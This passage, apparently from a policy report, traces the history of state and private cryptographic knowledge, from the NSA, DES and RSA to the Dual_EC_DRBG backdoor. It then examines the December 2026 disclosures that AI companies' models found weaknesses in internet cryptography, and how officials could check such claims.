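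For now, AI testing resembles the FAA's system, but with much less government involvement. Company employees do most of the work, but they don't formally represent the government, and no agency has to approve them. Outside scientists could probably learn to check that work quickly, as they did in Houston, if they had the records. But they would be less likely to realize they needed the records, because a failed safety test inside an AI company usually leaves no trace outside it. In the Gulf, satellites photographed the oil within days, so anyone could see that the first official estimates were too low.

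## Cryptography, where a state monopoly of knowledge ended

Drug makers, aircraft makers and oil companies knew more than their regulators from the start. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, the American government began far ahead, and universities and companies took about 30 years to catch up. Officials kept enough expertise to judge outsiders' discoveries, and they needed it in 2026, when AI companies told them about weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

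### The agency's head start

President Truman created the National Security Agency by secret order in 1952. The agency intercepted foreign communications and protected the government's own, as it still does. It hired mathematicians in large numbers and bought some of the fastest computers of the time. Hardly anyone else studied codes seriously, because soldiers, spies and diplomats were almost the only people who used them. A young mathematician interested in codes could either join the NSA and publish nothing or work on another subject.

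The NSA led in cryptography mainly because few people outside it were working on the subject, and the law protected that lead much less than it protected nuclear secrets. Officials could put a secrecy order on a patent application, and exporters of encryption equipment needed a licence because the government classed it as munitions. But no statute made cryptographic ideas secret from the moment they existed, as one did for nuclear Restricted Data, and cryptographers needed no scarce material like plutonium. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a general theory of secrecy in 1949.

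### What IBM knew in 1974

By the early 1970s banks were sending more of their business between computers and wanted to encrypt it. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher that companies and civilian agencies could use, and IBM offered one. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it relied on the NSA to evaluate the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

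According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency asked IBM to shorten its cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A key is the secret number that controls a cipher, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. With 56 bits there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 million billion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. They thought the machine would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford.

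Critics also distrusted the cipher's S-boxes, the tables it uses to scramble data. IBM had finalized their design in consultation with the NSA, and neither would explain it. Many people suspected a hidden weakness.

The critics were wrong about the tables. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by following how small changes in the input alter the output. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had found the same method by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet at the request of the NSA, which already knew of the method. The critics were right about the short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

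IBM, a private company, had independently discovered one of the NSA's most valuable secrets before most academics had begun to work on cryptography. The NSA could recognise what IBM had found, but it needed IBM to agree to keep it secret.

### Public keys, discovered twice

Older ciphers use the same key to lock and unlock a message, so two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. In public-key encryption, each person has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key can unlock it.

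In RSA, the best-known version, the published key can be the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, which is the private key, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those on an ordinary computer.

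James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised what was essentially the RSA algorithm in 1973. GCHQ told only the NSA. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976 without knowing about Ellis's work, and three researchers at MIT announced RSA the next year. GCHQ didn't publicly acknowledge that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

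| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA method | 1973, GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM and the NSA | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Flaw in the first Secure Hash Algorithm | By 1995, NSA | 1998 | At least 3 years |

The last row concerns a method of making digital fingerprints of files. The NSA replaced its design in 1995 without saying what was wrong with it. Three years later, two French researchers published an attack on the original. The table covers only secrets that outsiders eventually discovered, so it probably makes the agencies' lead look shorter than it was.

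### Review, Clipper and export licences

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break export rules. Hellman presented his group's work anyway, with the support of Stanford's lawyers. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, then withdrew the order after protests.

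The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 an American Council on Education study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but not order them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and the NSA seems to have asked for few changes, but the practice faded as the field grew. It let officials see American work early but gave them no control over research done elsewhere.

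By the 1990s the government was trying to influence which products people bought. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could have combined them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could encrypt calls with the chip that the police could not read. The chip checked the data meant for the police with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could find a forgery that passed in about 65,000 tries, which took well under an hour. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

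Export controls lasted longer. American companies generally had to limit the software they sold abroad to 40-bit keys, and DES had 65,536 times as many possible keys. In 1995 a researcher in France found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computing time on ordinary machines. Meanwhile, foreign companies could sell stronger products. The government was also facing Bernstein's free-speech challenge, and in January 2000 it let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

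### What the agency kept

The NSA had lost its monopoly on the knowledge, but it kept its mathematicians, its unpublished results and its interception network. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert and critic of the agency, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. He adds that the public knows very little about what those mathematicians have achieved since the Second World War.

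The NSA also kept its influence over standards, because NIST continued to consult it. NIST sometimes drew mostly on outsiders, as in 2001, when it replaced DES with a cipher by two Belgians after an open international competition. The NSA later approved this cipher for top secret documents. But the NSA itself wrote Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published as one of its recommended methods in 2006.

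Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a curve whose points mathematicians can add together. Adding a point to itself *s* times is easy, but working out *s* from the result is very hard. The generator holds a secret number *s* and two published points, P and Q. It releases most of *s*Q as its random output and uses *s*P to make its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. They can multiply the output by *d*, and since

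*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

they get the next secret number and can predict everything that follows. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so they would have to try about 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, without accusing anyone of knowing *d*. In 2013, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had controlled the writing of this one. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied deliberately weakening anything. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA had *d*, though it is hard to think of another good reason to promote a generator slower than its alternatives.

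NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG in 2013 and withdrew it the next year. Outside reviewers urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Dual_EC_DRBG's point Q with one of their own, taking over a weakness of the kind critics suspected the NSA of planting. In 2018 an international standards body refused to adopt two NSA ciphers, partly because delegates from allied countries did not trust the agency.

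The state could still tell companies which ciphers to use, but after this loss of trust, experts had good reason to ask whether it had other motives.

### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They had told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

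Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed (NSA, 2026). Post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. They should withstand such a computer, and the companies say the disclosed weaknesses do not affect them. But the NSA and two other agencies said the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight technology companies backed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

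Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He did not say whether British mathematicians had repeated the work or accepted the American assessment.

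Outsiders have to guess which algorithms the companies have weakened, and Soghoian collected the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves have a problem.

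Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it is faster than the designers intended, even if the attack is too slow to use. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be 268 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. This would explain how the companies could find real weaknesses even though *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

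### Why the companies told the government

VandeHei says the private talks date back to the summer. By then the government had shown, with its June order against Anthropic, that it could take a model off the market within hours, so AI companies had a reason to keep officials informed. The companies also use the affected cryptography, and security researchers customarily warn the people responsible for a flaw before publishing it.

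Reporting this kind of discovery also does a company little harm. The flaw is in old mathematics that somebody else chose, and finding it makes the company's model look impressive. But a failed safety test reflects badly on the company's own product, so the episode is weak evidence that AI companies would volunteer their worst test results. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the discovery dates are secret.

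Telling the government led the NSA to intervene. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a post on LessWrong, highlighted a broader claim from VandeHei's article, that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

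A first look resembles the voluntary review of 1981 but would be far easier to arrange. Inman had to win over academics at many universities, while three companies now do much of the leading American work. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

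The best argument for a pause is that a few months of secrecy would give banks and governments time to change their systems before anyone can exploit the weaknesses. This argument assumes that the NSA wants those changes to succeed, but the NSA would see new attacks first, and part of its job is to read other people's messages. It may have known about these weaknesses already. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" suggests otherwise, but GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for 27 years, so GCHQ's denials in this field are weak evidence.

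### The four tests

The state held most of the decisive knowledge in cryptography at the start, so on the first test the field is the reverse of the drug and oil industries. The second test is how the state gained access to private knowledge. Officials tried secrecy orders, export licences and voluntary review, and they learned of the 2026 findings because the companies chose to tell them. The state does best on the third test, because it could judge outsiders' work from the beginning and apparently still can. It does worst on the fourth, because most cryptographers and AI companies have never depended on the NSA for their income, although some academics needed federal grants.

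The state passes the third test partly because the NSA kept doing its own research, as Cohen and Levinthal would have advised. But cryptography is also unusually easy to check.

### Checking a proof and checking a model

In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message encrypted with it. About 600 volunteers spent eight months factoring the number, finishing in 1994. Anyone could confirm their answer by multiplying the two factors, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

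Checking an attack that is too slow to carry out takes more effort, but not much equipment. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, officials could ask for the method and run it on small curves. The standard attack on a 64-bit curve takes about 2^32 steps, or four billion, which a laptop can do in minutes. Officials could see whether the new method was faster and how its running time grew on larger curves. They would then need good mathematicians to decide whether the pattern continued up to 256 bits.

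Outside experts can review published research quickly. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate discovery of theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms. By 4 December, according to Soghoian, outside cryptographers had judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They had not needed Anthropic's model, training records or chips. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that nobody had even disclosed whether the secret weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break a standard completely.

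Claims about a frontier model are rarely so easy to check. A company can demonstrate a dangerous ability, much as a cryptographer demonstrates an attack, but its only evidence that a model is safe is a record of tests that found no problems. Cryptographers can't prove that most ciphers are secure either, but they publish the designs and let strangers attack them for years. AI companies, by contrast, keep their best models' weights private and replace the models every few months.

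Both kinds of claim came up in the companies' private talks with officials. The NSA's mathematicians could check the weaknesses that the models had found. But the companies' belief that they could crack encryption with enough compute was a forecast about their own models. To check that forecast, officials would have needed the models, a great deal of compute, and people who knew how to use them.
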